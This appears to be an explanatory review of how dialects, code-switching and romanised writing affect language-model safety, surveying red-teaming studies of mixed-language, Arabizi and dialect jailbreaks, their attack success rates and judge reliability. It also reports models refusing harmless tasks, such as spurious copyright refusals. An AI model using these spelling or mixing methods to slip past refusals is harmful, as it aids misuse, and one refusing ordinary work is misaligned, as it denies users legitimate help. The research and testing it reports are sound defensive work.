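# Dialects, code-switching and romanised writing in AI safety: the failures and the expertise needed to find them

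## What are dialects, code-switching and romanised writing, and who uses them?

A large language model is a program that learns from large collections of text and responds to what users type. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and test whether the training works. Outside English, most of this testing uses the standard language, the codified form taught in schools and used in newspapers and official documents. In everyday writing, many people instead type the dialect they speak at home, mix two languages in one sentence, or spell their language in Latin letters because their phone makes that easy.

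### Standard language, dialect and diglossia

Linguists use "variety" as a neutral word for any form of a language, whether standard, dialect or mixture. A dialect is a regional or social variety with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, such as Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. A register is a way of speaking or writing that suits a situation, from formal to slang. An English speaker who writes "purchase" in a contract and says "buy" in a shop has changed register, but both words are standard English.

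In some communities, people use the standard language in some situations and a dialect in others. *Diglossia* (Ferguson, 1959) gave this situation its English name and described four cases: Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole. Each has a "high" variety, which has a respected literature and is learned largely at school, and one or more "low" varieties, which people speak at home. Diglossia differs from other uses of a standard alongside dialects because no part of the community uses the high variety for ordinary conversation. In Persian, by contrast, the standard is close to what some people in Tehran speak.

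Arabic is the main example here. Its speakers use Classical Arabic, whose present-day form is Modern Standard Arabic, for sermons, parliamentary speeches and news broadcasts, and their dialect with family and friends. They read a newspaper aloud in the formal variety and then discuss it in dialect. A speaker who uses the formal variety while shopping invites ridicule, as does an outsider who gives a formal speech in fluent dialect.

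Classical Arabic and the dialects also differ a good deal in grammar and vocabulary. Classical Arabic marks three cases on nouns, while the dialects mark none. Many common ideas have a different word in each, so the choice of word immediately shows which variety the speaker is using. Ferguson lists *ʾanfun* in Classical Arabic and *manakhir* in Cairo for "nose", and *al-ʾāna* and *dilwaʾti* for "now". A newspaper quoting someone who used the Cairo word for "see" replaces it with the classical word. English has similar pairs, such as "children" and "kids", but the gap is smaller because English speakers can write and say both. The survey *Automatic Arabic Dialect Identification Systems for Written Texts* (2020) points out that the dialects also differ from one another in sounds, word forms and sentence structure.

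How people learn each variety affects who can test a model in it. Children pick up the dialect from adults and from each other, without anyone explaining its grammar. They learn the standard through lessons and rules, and Ferguson thought that speakers almost never become as comfortable in it as they are in the dialect. Foreigners tend to learn the standard instead. An educated Arab whom a foreigner asks for help will normally teach the standard forms and insist that these are the only ones to use. Some educated Arabs told Ferguson that they never spoke dialect, though direct observation showed that they spoke it constantly.

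Ferguson relied mainly on his own experience and called his remarks impressionistic, and one part of his account is now out of date. In 1959 most writing was in the high variety, and the low varieties had no settled spelling. They still mostly lack one, but people now write in them every day. *Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models for Egyptian Arabic, reports that speakers often write the dialect in both Arabic and Latin script. It cites Wikipedia for a figure of over 100 million native speakers.

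### Code-switching

Code-switching, which many papers call code-mixing, means using two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 studies, distinguishes switching between sentences from switching within them. If someone finishes a sentence in Hindi and starts the next in English, each sentence is still in one language. When they put English words into a Hindi sentence, a reader needs both languages to understand a single clause.

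Some mixtures are common enough to have names. Hinglish is everyday speech and writing that mixes Hindi and English, often in Latin letters. Singlish is the colloquial English of Singapore, with words and grammar from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), who build safety filters at Singapore's government technology agency, describe it in *LIONGUARD 2* as a blend that also includes local slang, abbreviations and dialect forms. Singlish falls between a mixture and a separate dialect, because a Singaporean can use its Malay words without being able to hold a conversation in Malay.

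### Romanised writing

Romanised writing puts a language that normally uses another script into Latin letters, usually without fixed spelling. The Arabic form, Arabizi, developed because early phones did not properly support the Arabic script. Writers choose the Latin letters that seem closest to the sound, and use numerals where no letter is close enough. The numeral 3 stands for the consonant ع, which it resembles in mirror image, and 7 stands for ح. Arabizi can represent Modern Standard Arabic, but people use it mostly for dialect.

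Without a spelling rule, people can write the same word in many ways. For *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues asked speakers of Algerian, Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic to write common words from their dialects in Latin letters. The 25 responses for the Egyptian word for "you say" contained eight spellings. Eight people wrote *bet2ol* and seven wrote *bet2ool*, while four of the spellings appeared only once. Across all 210 words, the average number of spellings per word ranged from 3.8 in Lebanese to 6.6 in Algerian.

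Some of this variation is regional. Writers in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia often use 9 for the letter ق. The Egyptian and Lebanese writers in the data never do, and commonly use 2. The numeral 8 stands for a "gh" sound in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia and for an "h" in Algeria and Morocco. Readers notice such habits. When Keleg and colleagues showed people romanised sentences that contained no country-specific words, the Egyptian, Lebanese and Moroccan readers recognised at least 90% of those by writers from their own country. The Algerian and Tunisian readers did so less reliably, though the percentages are rough because there were only two readers per country. Even readers who know the local habits need context to tell whether *matar* means "airport" or "rain".

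Hindi speakers also romanise, though they use only Latin letters. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Invisible Gap* that the result is still Hindi, not English, in vocabulary, grammar and register.

### The same question in several forms

"How are you?" shows the differences well. The Arabic-script forms in the table come from a list of greetings in *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred language models, and the first two Hindi forms come from Sharma and colleagues. The Hinglish line is instead a real message to an Indian maternal health service, in which the sender asks what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the message.

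| Form | Wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | كيف حالك؟ (*kayfa ḥāluka*) | Starting point for Arabic |
| Egyptian Arabic | عامل إيه؟ (*ʿāmil ʾēh*) | Words, grammar and tone; the script stays |
| Arabizi | *3amel eh* | Script only; the words are still Egyptian |
| Hindi in Devanagari | आप कैसे हैं | Starting point for Hindi |
| Hindi in Latin letters | *aap kaise hain* | Script only |
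| Hinglish | *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye* | An English word in a Hindi sentence, with loose spelling |

The Egyptian greeting shares no words with the standard one. It literally means "what are you doing?", and its question word comes last rather than first, as in the standard greeting. That word, *ʾēh*, is the Cairo word for "what" that Ferguson listed in 1959. Someone who had learned only Modern Standard Arabic could read every letter of the Egyptian phrase and still not recognise it as a greeting.

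The only English word in the Hinglish message is "month". The spelling may be the harder part for a reader or a program, because the writer spells the Hindi word for "what" as *kya* and a few words later as *ky*, and drops vowels elsewhere.

Going from standard English to Singlish changes the words, grammar and tone but keeps the Latin script. Much of a sentence may still look like English to an outsider, who can miss what the local words add.

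### How many people write this way

Nobody seems to have a good worldwide count. Sheth and colleagues report that about 43% of people are bilingual and a further 13% trilingual, but one of their two sources is Preply, a company that sells language lessons. These figures also don't measure how many people mix languages in writing.

Message logs provide better evidence. Khullar and colleagues sampled 3,153 messages from about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations between a maternal health organisation in India and its users, mostly mothers, pregnant women and caregivers. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were in Latin letters, or 82% (the paper's text says 83%). The share was 73% for Telugu, 64% for Punjabi, 45% for Kannada, 41% for Nepali and 39% for Marathi. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use the Devanagari script, so the difficulty of typing it cannot fully explain why Hindi speakers romanise so much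 more.

These figures describe one health service, and the researchers drew the sample to cover all the languages and a range of message lengths, which may have shifted the shares somewhat. Sharma and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of Indians communicate with digital systems in romanised form. That may well be right, but it is an extrapolation, because the percentages they offer in support come from this same health service.

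The use of romanised Arabic, or Arabizi, may be declining. Keleg and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers in the summer of 2025, and in each of the five main countries more people said their use of Arabizi had fallen since they began texting than said it had risen. Egypt stood out, with ten respondents who had given it up and eight who had never used it. Those who still used it mentioned typing speed, the ease of mixing languages without changing keyboards, and relatives or friends who cannot read the Arabic script. Keleg and colleagues distributed the survey through social media and researchers' mailing lists, and they say it does not represent any country's population. They also cite a 2024 thesis that found Arabizi in wide use among Egyptians aged 17 to 23. An Egyptian who gives up Arabizi has not necessarily switched to Modern Standard Arabic, since people can also write dialect in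 Arabic letters.

### Terms from safety testing

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully. The tester sends requests that the model should refuse, often disguised, and records the answers. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer. Rates from two studies are often not comparable because studies define "unsafe" differently. Some count any answer that is not a refusal, while others count only answers that would help with the harmful request.

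A guard model is a classifier that works alongside the main model and labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The filter that Tan and colleagues built can check a user's prompt before it reaches the chatbot and the chatbot's reply before it reaches the user.

When researchers have thousands of answers to check for safety, they often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers in place of a person. Khullar and colleagues used one to assess, from another model's written reasoning, whether that model had understood the patient's message.

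To check a judge, or a pair of human labellers, researchers compare their labels. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will still agree part of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When annotators at the Indian health service independently sorted 200 messages by urgency, they agreed on 87.5% of them, for a kappa of 0.74. That kappa implies they would have agreed on about 52% by chance alone. Two sets of labels with the same raw agreement can have different kappas, because chance agreement depends on how often each label occurs. The annotators agreed on 88.2% of the romanised Hindi messages and the same share of the romanised Punjabi ones, but kappa was 0.744 for Hindi and 0.767 for Punjabi.

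Kappa measures only whether two labellers agree, so two people who misread a dialect in the same way will score well. Catching their error takes vernacular competence, the ability to understand, produce and judge an everyday non-standard variety as its users do. Whether AI safety work particularly needs this competence depends on three questions. Do models and their filters fail more often when people write in dialect, in mixed language or in Latin letters? If they do, is command of these forms a separate skill, or does it come with fluency in the standard language and knowledge of the culture? And which models, and which of the people who test them, have it?

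## Do mixed-language and romanised requests get unsafe answers more often?

Tests from 2024 found that mixed-language and romanised requests got unsafe answers more often, but how much more depended heavily on the model and on how the researchers had produced the text. A larger benchmark from 2026 found that romanised text got unsafe answers less often, but most of its items are harmless tasks, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 2024 tests. None of the three studies used messages that people had actually written in a mixed or romanised form, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 tests on 2026 models.

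### Requests that mix up to ten languages

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024), a preprint published in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, makes the broadest claim. Its test, CSRT, starts from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that other researchers had translated by hand from English into nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Bengali and Javanese. OpenAI's GPT-4o then merged the ten versions of each request into one sentence. The average sentence contains 7.8 languages. English makes up about a fifth of the text, and each other language makes up between 7.5% and 10.4%.

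Yoo and colleagues sent these queries to ten models, the commercial ones in May and June 2024, and used GPT-4o again as the judge. An attack succeeds if the answer breaks ethical, legal or safety guidelines. They published the success rates below, in percent, for six of the models, alongside rates for the same requests in a single language. The last row is a simple average of the six.

| Model | English | Javanese | Mixed |
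|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 19.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 21.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1 | 37.2 | 43.2 |
| Average | 14.2 | 26.0 | 30.4 |

Each of the six models gave between 1.9 and 2.5 times as many unsafe answers to the mixed queries as to the English ones. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, that means about ten unsafe answers instead of four. The average attack success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.4%, an increase of 16 percentage points, or 114%. The paper's headline claim, that mixed queries achieve 46.7% more successful attacks than English ones, doesn't follow from these rates. The figure matches Qwen's success rate on the mixed queries, 46.74%, though this may be a coincidence.

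Much of this increase appears without any mixing. Javanese, a language with little training data, alone brings the average to 26.0%, only about four points below the ten-language mixture. Claude 3 Sonnet did worse in Javanese than on the mixture, and worse still in Korean, at 13.4%. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude on these requests, because MultiJail draws mainly on data that Anthropic had published. That would explain the low English rate, but the Korean rate suggests that the protection carried over only partly to other languages.

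No community speaks a mixture of ten languages, and *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classes such text as a synthetic "hyper-mixed" scenario for stress-testing safety. The survey also explains that bilingual speakers who switch within a sentence tend to do so where the word order of both languages fits, and don't switch between a word's root and an ending that cannot stand alone. The CSRT sentences, by contrast, change language at almost every word. Yet the survey presents code-switching within a sentence as a proven way round safety filters, with CSRT as its main evidence.

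Yoo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 (8B) on versions with two, four, six and eight languages, which come closer to ordinary usage. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of languages and the share of languages with little training data rose, and even two-language mixtures succeeded more often than single-language requests. But only nine of the 45 possible pairs of the study's ten languages include English, and the rest include combinations few people use, such as Korean with Swahili. The result for pairs is therefore weak evidence about a Vietnamese student who drops English words into a message, and it provides no direct evidence about Hinglish because the set contains no Hindi.

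The average success rate on the same six models fell from 30.4% to 26.2% when a language model, rather than human translators, translated the English requests, even though the six models understood more of the requests. Yoo and colleagues think this is because the human translations used slang and jargon that refer to harmful things indirectly, while the machine translations used formal words that models easily recognise. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, informal wording weakens safety even without mixing languages.

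To check the judge, GPT-4o, one of the researchers graded 120 answers by hand. The paper gives GPT-4o a score of 90.4 for agreement with those grades on harmfulness, against 61.0 for Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. The English results still look odd. GPT-4o's own answers contained a refusal phrase 99.2% of the time, yet the judge marked 13.7% of them unsafe, so nearly all of the "unsafe" answers must also have contained a refusal. A model can produce such an answer by starting to help and then stopping, or by refusing and then supplying the details anyway, but it is hard to believe that GPT-4o did this in one out of eight English answers.

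Two Arabic projects give further reason to doubt automated judges. *Jais 2* describes a rerun of an Arabic safety benchmark in which GPT-4o, the judge, marked many answers unsafe that human checkers found harmless. The developers rewrote one of the judge's questions and later switched to GPT-5. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also found that automated judges such as GPT-4o performed poorly compared with human annotators. The CSRT judge had an easier task because it received an English translation of each request and the models mostly replied in English. The direction of the CSRT result is therefore probably right, but the exact rates are less certain.

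### Arabic in Latin letters

Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, avoided the problem of the judge by reading the answers themselves. They used GPT-3.5 to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, an English test set, into Modern Standard Arabic, and proofread the result. They then converted the Arabic letter by letter into three Latin forms: Arabizi with numerals, Arabizi with ordinary letters in place of the numerals, and the accented transliteration that language learners and linguists use. They sent all of these to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, along with English and English "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking numerals.

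They sorted each answer into one of five types: an outright refusal, a refusal phrased as advice, a translation of the request, a misunderstanding, or an unsafe answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe and, next to it, the percentage that only translated or misunderstood the request. The rest were refusals.

| Form of the request | GPT-4: unsafe | GPT-4: translated or misunderstood | Claude 3 Sonnet: unsafe | Claude 3 Sonnet: translated or misunderstood |
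|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| English leetspeak | 3.5 | 28.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Arabizi with numerals | 3.5 | 79.4 | 1.9 | 53.5 |
| Arabizi without numerals | 10.2 | 57.5 | 4.6 | 34.6 |
| Accented transliteration | 12.1 | 52.1 | 2.9 | 7.1 |

In tests by Al Ghanim and colleagues, Arabic requests written in Latin letters got more unsafe answers than requests in standard Arabic. The researchers conclude that standard Arabic failed to produce unsafe content, but their counts include some. GPT-4 gave 13 unsafe answers to the 520 standard Arabic requests, and 33 when the researchers added a phrase that nudges a model to comply. With accented transliteration, it gave 63. Claude 3 Sonnet gave one unsafe answer in standard Arabic and 24 in Arabizi without numerals.

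Arabizi with numerals, the form closest to what young Arabic speakers type, had the smallest effect. On GPT-4 it produced 18 unsafe answers, five more than standard Arabic and the same number as English leetspeak. Accented transliteration, which hardly anyone uses to chat, had the largest effect on GPT-4. The study is therefore good evidence that unusual spelling can get past a model's refusals, but rather weak evidence about whether ordinary Arabizi users get unsafe answers more often.

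The low rate of unsafe answers for Arabizi with numerals is not quite reassuring, because GPT-4 misunderstood most of the requests. Among the answers in which it either refused or gave unsafe help, the unsafe share rises from 2.6% in standard Arabic to about 17% in Arabizi with numerals, 24% in Arabizi without them and 25% in accented transliteration. This comparison is rough, since the requests GPT-4 understood may differ from those it didn't. A newer model that reads Arabizi well would have to refuse unsafe requests rather than misunderstand them, and these results don't show whether it would.

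The conversion also produced text unlike ordinary Arabizi. People mostly use Arabizi for dialect, but these requests were in standard Arabic. Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, so a letter-by-letter conversion does too, and *qalam* ("pen") becomes *8lm*. Someone typing by ear would normally put in vowels, as the Egyptians who wrote *bet2ol* did. Al Ghanim and colleagues also use 8 for ق, while the North African and Egyptian writers whom Keleg and colleagues studied tend to use 9 or 2. Real Arabizi might confuse GPT-4 less than this text did, but the study doesn't show whether that would produce more unsafe answers or more refusals.

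The researchers read the answers by hand and found some that automatic scoring could misclassify. One model responded to a request about a bomb with information about an Egyptian desert of that name, which a simple check for refusal phrases would have counted as a successful attack. At least 14% of Claude's refusals in accented transliteration cited copyright, although the requests had nothing to do with copyrighted work. Claude also refused on copyright grounds when asked in the same script for a blog post about friendship and love, so a refusal of this sort doesn't mean that the model noticed anything harmful.

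As a defence, Al Ghanim and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a standing instruction to convert unusual forms of writing into ordinary language and translate them into English before answering. Unsafe answers to the accented transliteration fell from 12.1% to 0.8%, and refusals of both kinds rose from 36% to 83%. So GPT-4 could usually identify these requests as harmful once it had translated them.

Their finding that standard Arabic was close to safe should not be generalised beyond 2024 or beyond AdvBench. Abed and colleagues wrote 801 Arabic prompts by hand, covering eight kinds of attack, and had people grade the answers of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the models failed on about half of the unsafe prompts. Those prompts include deliberate attack techniques, so the rates are not comparable with GPT-4's 2.5%, but they do show that standard Arabic should not be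 treated as a safe baseline.

### Native and Latin script in South Asia

In contrast, *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) suggests, on its face, that romanising a request makes a model safer. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-4 and LLaMA 4 Maverick, on a benchmark of 45,216 prompts in twelve South Asian languages. Averaged over models and languages, the "jailbreak success rate" was 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in Latin letters and 0.488 in a mixture of the two.

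Pattnayak and Chowdhuri define a successful attack in an unusual way. They set ordinary tasks on Wikipedia passages, such as writing a summary, and put each task inside a "wrapper", text that presses the model to ignore its instructions, play a role or use a certain output format. The model had to return a short structured reply giving a decision to comply, refuse or abstain, and a reason. Any decision to comply counted as a successful attack. One of their scoring examples, in Odia, asks the model to process two sentences about how a door closes an entrance and keeps a house secure. The model complies but gives a reason about geography and population, unrelated to the text, and they score the response as jailbroken.

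This can be a sensible measure of whether adversarial phrasing changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often models give harmful answers. When the researchers examined 100 of the replies to wrapped tasks, they found no unsafe content, and the main fault was that models refused harmless work. Only 1,860 of the prompts, about 4%, ask for something truly harmful, and the script comparison doesn't use them.

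The benchmark counts a reply that breaks the required format as an abstention, not as a successful attack. A model that loses track of a romanised passage and returns garbled output would therefore look safer than one that understood it. The averages for each script do not separate garbled replies from real refusals. It is also unclear how abstentions enter the rates. For Sarvam 1 Base, an Indian model, the paper gives an attack success rate of 0.959 and an abstention rate of 0.849, which can hardly both be shares of the same items.

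When the models could answer in free text, without having to declare a decision, they completed 93.4% to 100% of the wrapped tasks, as one would hope for requests to summarise an encyclopedia article. On the harmful requests in free text, they failed to refuse 12% to 21% of the time, though there were only 60 such requests, five per language. The large gap between these figures suggests that the main success rate is a poor measure of harm.

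The effect of script also varied widely between models. Romanisation lowered the success rate by 0.64 for Gemma 2 (9B) and 0.59 for Cohere's Command-A, but only by 0.09 for GPT-4o, and hardly at all for Qwen 1.5 (7B) and Sarvam. By language, the rate fell most for Urdu, from 0.800 to 0.369, and least for Tamil, from 0.679 to 0.448. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri link the drop to how models split romanised text into pieces, but caution that it may depend on the reply format and the type of model.

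The romanised text came from a transliteration engine with standardised spellings, which the researchers acknowledge may miss the irregular spelling of real users. Their "mixed" condition alternates lines in native script with lines in Latin letters, but the language stays the same, so it is not code-switching.

The paper opens with one harmful request, which several models answered unsafely in Odia script but often refused in Latin letters. It then gives the average drop of 0.34 as though both results concerned the same thing, but that average comes from the harmless tasks. A single example in one language isn't enough to show that romanised requests are safer.

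### Why the results can all be true

Al Ghanim and colleagues counted unsafe answers that people had read, while Yoo and colleagues counted answers that GPT-4o had labelled unsafe. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri mostly counted harmless tasks that a model agreed to do. An unfamiliar form of writing can raise some of these counts and lower others.

When a model struggles to read a harmless task, it complies less often, and the IndicJR rate falls. When the request is harmful, the same difficulty makes the model less likely to understand enough to give dangerous help, but also less likely to recognise that it should refuse. Unsafe answers become more common when refusals fall faster than comprehension. GPT-4's refusals fell from 95% in standard Arabic to 17% in Arabizi with numerals, but most of the lost refusals became translations or misunderstandings, and only a few became unsafe answers. On the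 CSRT queries, GPT-4o's rate of relevant answers fell from 89% to 67%, while its unsafe answers nearly doubled.

That reading fits all three studies, though none was designed to test it. A direct test would send a model the same harmful requests in native script, in real users' romanised spelling and in a natural two-language mixture. It would record whether the model understood each request separately from whether the answer was harmful. The answers would need human graders who can read all three forms.

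### Evidence on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the CSRT queries or the Arabizi requests on 2026 models. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet are several generations old, so their rates shouldn't be used to estimate the risk of using a current system.

*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests for African languages, is the closest to a retest. It tries a code-switching attack in six languages on twelve models and compares it with direct requests on each model. The attack worked better than direct requests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and worse on Gemini 3.1. This reversal between two generations of Google's models is a good reason not to treat code-switching as a reliable weakness of models in general. It doesn't prove that Google fixed the problem, because the comparison also depends on how each model handled the direct requests.

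At least one study, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), has red-teamed models in Hinglish, using altered, sound-based spellings. Gupta's survey cites it as evidence that noisy romanisation can hide harmful intent from safety filters. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) instead tests models for social stereotypes in Indian languages and Hinglish, and finds fewer stereotypes from open models in Hinglish than in single languages. The suggested reason is that models have seen little Hinglish, and the lower score would then reflect weak knowledge more than good behaviour. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tests how well 19 models understand and follow romanised instructions that mix Indian languages with English. Native bilinguals checked that the text kept its meaning and sounded natural. Accuracy drops sharply on this mixed input. *Indi-RomCoM* does not measure whether the models refuse harmful requests, but researchers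 could use the same kind of checked text to test that.

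## Does asking in a spoken dialect weaken a model's safety?

Asking in a spoken dialect weakens some models' safety, though on average by only a few percentage points. The best evidence comes from two 2026 studies of Arabic. The larger one put the same 8,270 harmful requests into Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, and three of the four models gave unsafe answers somewhat more often in dialect. Within individual categories of harm, the rate sometimes rose by more than 15 points, and once by 30. In the second study, native speakers wrote the requests, and the models gave very few unsafe answers. It doesn't report separate rates for each variety, so it doesn't show whether dialect made a difference.

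### The same request in six varieties

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) combines harmful prompts from nine existing test sets with 100 new ones on defamation, all put into Modern Standard Arabic. After people had checked that the prompts were harmful, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash translated each one into Egyptian, Syrian, Lebanese, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, bringing the total to 49,620 prompts. So far, a native speaker has checked only a sample of the Egyptian versions.

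All six versions contain the same request, so any difference in the answers should come from the wording, not the topic. Earlier Arabic test sets could not separate these effects because they used only Standard Arabic, did not label the dialects, or did not put the same request into several varieties.

A guard model, Qwen3Guard, labelled each answer safe, controversial or unsafe. Abdelnasser and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human labels more often than two other guard models did, and they count both "controversial" and "unsafe" answers as successful attacks. For each model they calculate the attack success rate in eleven categories of harm, such as violent crime, hate and intellectual property, and take the plain average of the eleven. Their main measure is the change in that average:

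Dialect Shift = average success rate in the dialect − average success rate in Modern Standard Arabic

A positive shift means that the model gave more unsafe answers in the dialect. They call their second measure Category-Specific Dialect Deviation. It shows whether one category moved more or less than the model's average did:

category deviation = change in that category − Dialect Shift

For example, in the intellectual property category, which covers requests for copyrighted or confidential material, the success rate for ALLaM 2, an Arabic-centred model with 7 billion parameters, was 22.9% in Modern Standard Arabic and 40.4% in Moroccan. That is a change of 17.5 points. The model's Dialect Shift for Moroccan was 0.9 points, so the deviation is 17.5 − 0.9 = 16.6 points.

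The category has 166 prompts, so the rise is from 38 unsafe answers to 67. ALLaM answered 42 of the prompts unsafely only in Moroccan Arabic and 13 only in standard Arabic, so the rewording made some answers safer.

The deviation can mislead on its own because it can be positive even when a model's unsafe answers in a category fall. In Syrian, ALLaM's unsafe answers for hate speech fell from 3.3% to 3.0%, but the deviation is +0.6 points because the model's average fell further.

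### The average shifts

Abdelnasser and colleagues tested all six versions on three Arabic-centred models and on Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model with 27 billion parameters. The table gives average success rates across the eleven categories, in percent, and shifts in percentage points.

| Model | Modern Standard Arabic | Lowest and highest dialect | Dialect Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 (7B) | 7.4 | 5.8 to 8.3 | −0.8 on average |
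| Fanar 2 (27B) | 11.4 | 12.5 to 13.6 | +1.5 on average |
| Karnak 1 (41B) | 21.5 | 24.1 to 26.6 | +3.9 on average |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 1.3 | 3.4 to 5.9 | +2.0 to +4.6 |

ALLaM's mean shift is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.7 to +0.1), though it gave significantly fewer unsafe answers in the Saudi and Egyptian dialects than in standard Arabic. Fanar's mean shift is small but probably real (interval 0.4 to 2.6). Karnak was less safe in all five dialects than in standard Arabic, with the largest shift, 5.1 points, in Lebanese.

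Qwen 3.8 had by far the lowest rate of unsafe answers in Modern Standard Arabic. Its rate also had the largest proportional rise in the dialects, to between 2.6 and 4.5 times that level, but its highest dialect average was still lower than ALLaM's average in Modern Standard Arabic. Among these four models, switching models would change the number of unsafe answers more than switching varieties of Arabic.

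Misjudgement of dialect by the guard model, Qwen3Guard, is unlikely to explain much of these results, because the models hardly ever answered in dialect. People labelled 1,440 answers from the three Arabic-centred models and found that 98.5% were in Modern Standard Arabic, whatever the variety of the request. The Moroccan results for ALLaM are a little less certain, because 13 of the 22 dialect answers were Moroccan ones from that model, and nobody has tested Qwen3Guard on answers in dialect.

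The size of the shift depends on the guard model. Over all 8,270 prompts, Qwen3Guard labels 1.4% of Qwen 3.8's answers unsafe for prompts in the standard language and between 2.5% and 3.6% for prompts in the dialects. PolyGuard's labels show almost no difference, but PolyGuard missed most of the answers that people had labelled unsafe.

### Large changes behind small averages

The next table shows the categories that moved most, along with one that hardly moved. The figures are again success rates in percent.

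| Model and category | Modern Standard Arabic | Five dialects |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, intellectual property | 22.9 | 28.3 to 40.4 |
| ALLaM, indiscriminate weapons | 19.5 | 7.4 to 14.3 |
| Fanar, intellectual property | 30.1 | 30.7 to 42.2 |
| Karnak, intellectual property | 62.7 | 59.6 to 63.9 |
| Karnak, indiscriminate weapons | 42.9 | 50.2 to 59.3 |
| Qwen 3.8, intellectual property | 3.0 | 17.5 to 33.1 |

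ALLaM's average hardly changed because two large shifts cancelled out: in every dialect, it became more likely to help with intellectual property violations and less likely to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Excluding the weapons category would change its mean shift from −0.8 to about zero, while excluding intellectual property would change its Moroccan shift from +0.9 to about −0.8.

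An average can also hide a large change in one category. Each category counts for one eleventh of the average, so a 30-point rise in one of them adds less than three points. The same rise in the intellectual property category barely changes the plain success rate over all prompts, because its 166 prompts make up only 2% of the benchmark. So dialect can seem to have almost no effect on Qwen 3.8 overall, even though the model's unsafe answers in this category rise from about 5 to as many as 55.

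The average also leaves out 42% of the prompts. Abdelnasser and colleagues put these 3,503 prompts into a mixed "other" group that doesn't count towards the Dialect Shift.

How much these changes matter depends on the category. A model that reproduces copyrighted text when asked in Moroccan Arabic but not in Modern Standard Arabic is inconsistent, but this harms few people. Karnak's weapons result is more worrying. In Lebanese, it gave unsafe answers to 58 weapons requests that it had handled safely in Modern Standard Arabic, and the reverse happened for only 20. But Karnak also failed on 43% of the weapons requests in Modern Standard Arabic, so its developers would have found a serious problem without testing any dialect.

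ALLaM's improvement on weapons may mean that it refused more of the requests in dialect, or only that it understood fewer of them. *TukaBench*, the benchmark for African languages, also compared direct requests in English with the same requests in African languages. The attack success rate rose for some models and fell for others, but the share of answers that missed the point rose sharply almost everywhere, and refusals became less common. A guard model would normally classify a confused answer as safe.

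Some categories have too few prompts to support any conclusion. ALLaM's rate for suicide and self-harm doubled from 3.6% to 7.3% in Syrian, but the change comes from four prompts. The three Arabic-centred models give 165 combinations of model, category and dialect, so some large differences will appear by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, ALLaM's rise for intellectual property remained significant in Saudi and Moroccan, and Fanar's only in Saudi. Qwen 3.8's rise was highly significant in all five dialects.

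### Requests that native speakers wrote

Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) hired people to write the 24,051 prompts in *ArabicDialectSafety*, because machine-translated prompts can sound unlike anything a person would type. The prompts are in Modern Standard Arabic and the Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan dialects. Four regional teams spent six weeks writing them, with the Syrian team also producing the standard and Palestinian prompts. The teams had instructions to write as a real person might and to avoid far-fetched scenarios. About four fifths of the prompts are harmful, and the rest are safe questions on the same subjects, such as how a compliment differs from harassment.

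The writers checked each other's work, and their labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88 for whether a prompt was safe, 0.81 for the category of harm and 0.91 for the dialect. This makes the collection a much better guide than a translated set to how people phrase things. However, it is not a paired test, because the writers added a dialect version mainly where the wording differed meaningfully from the standard, and nearly half the prompts are in Modern Standard Arabic.

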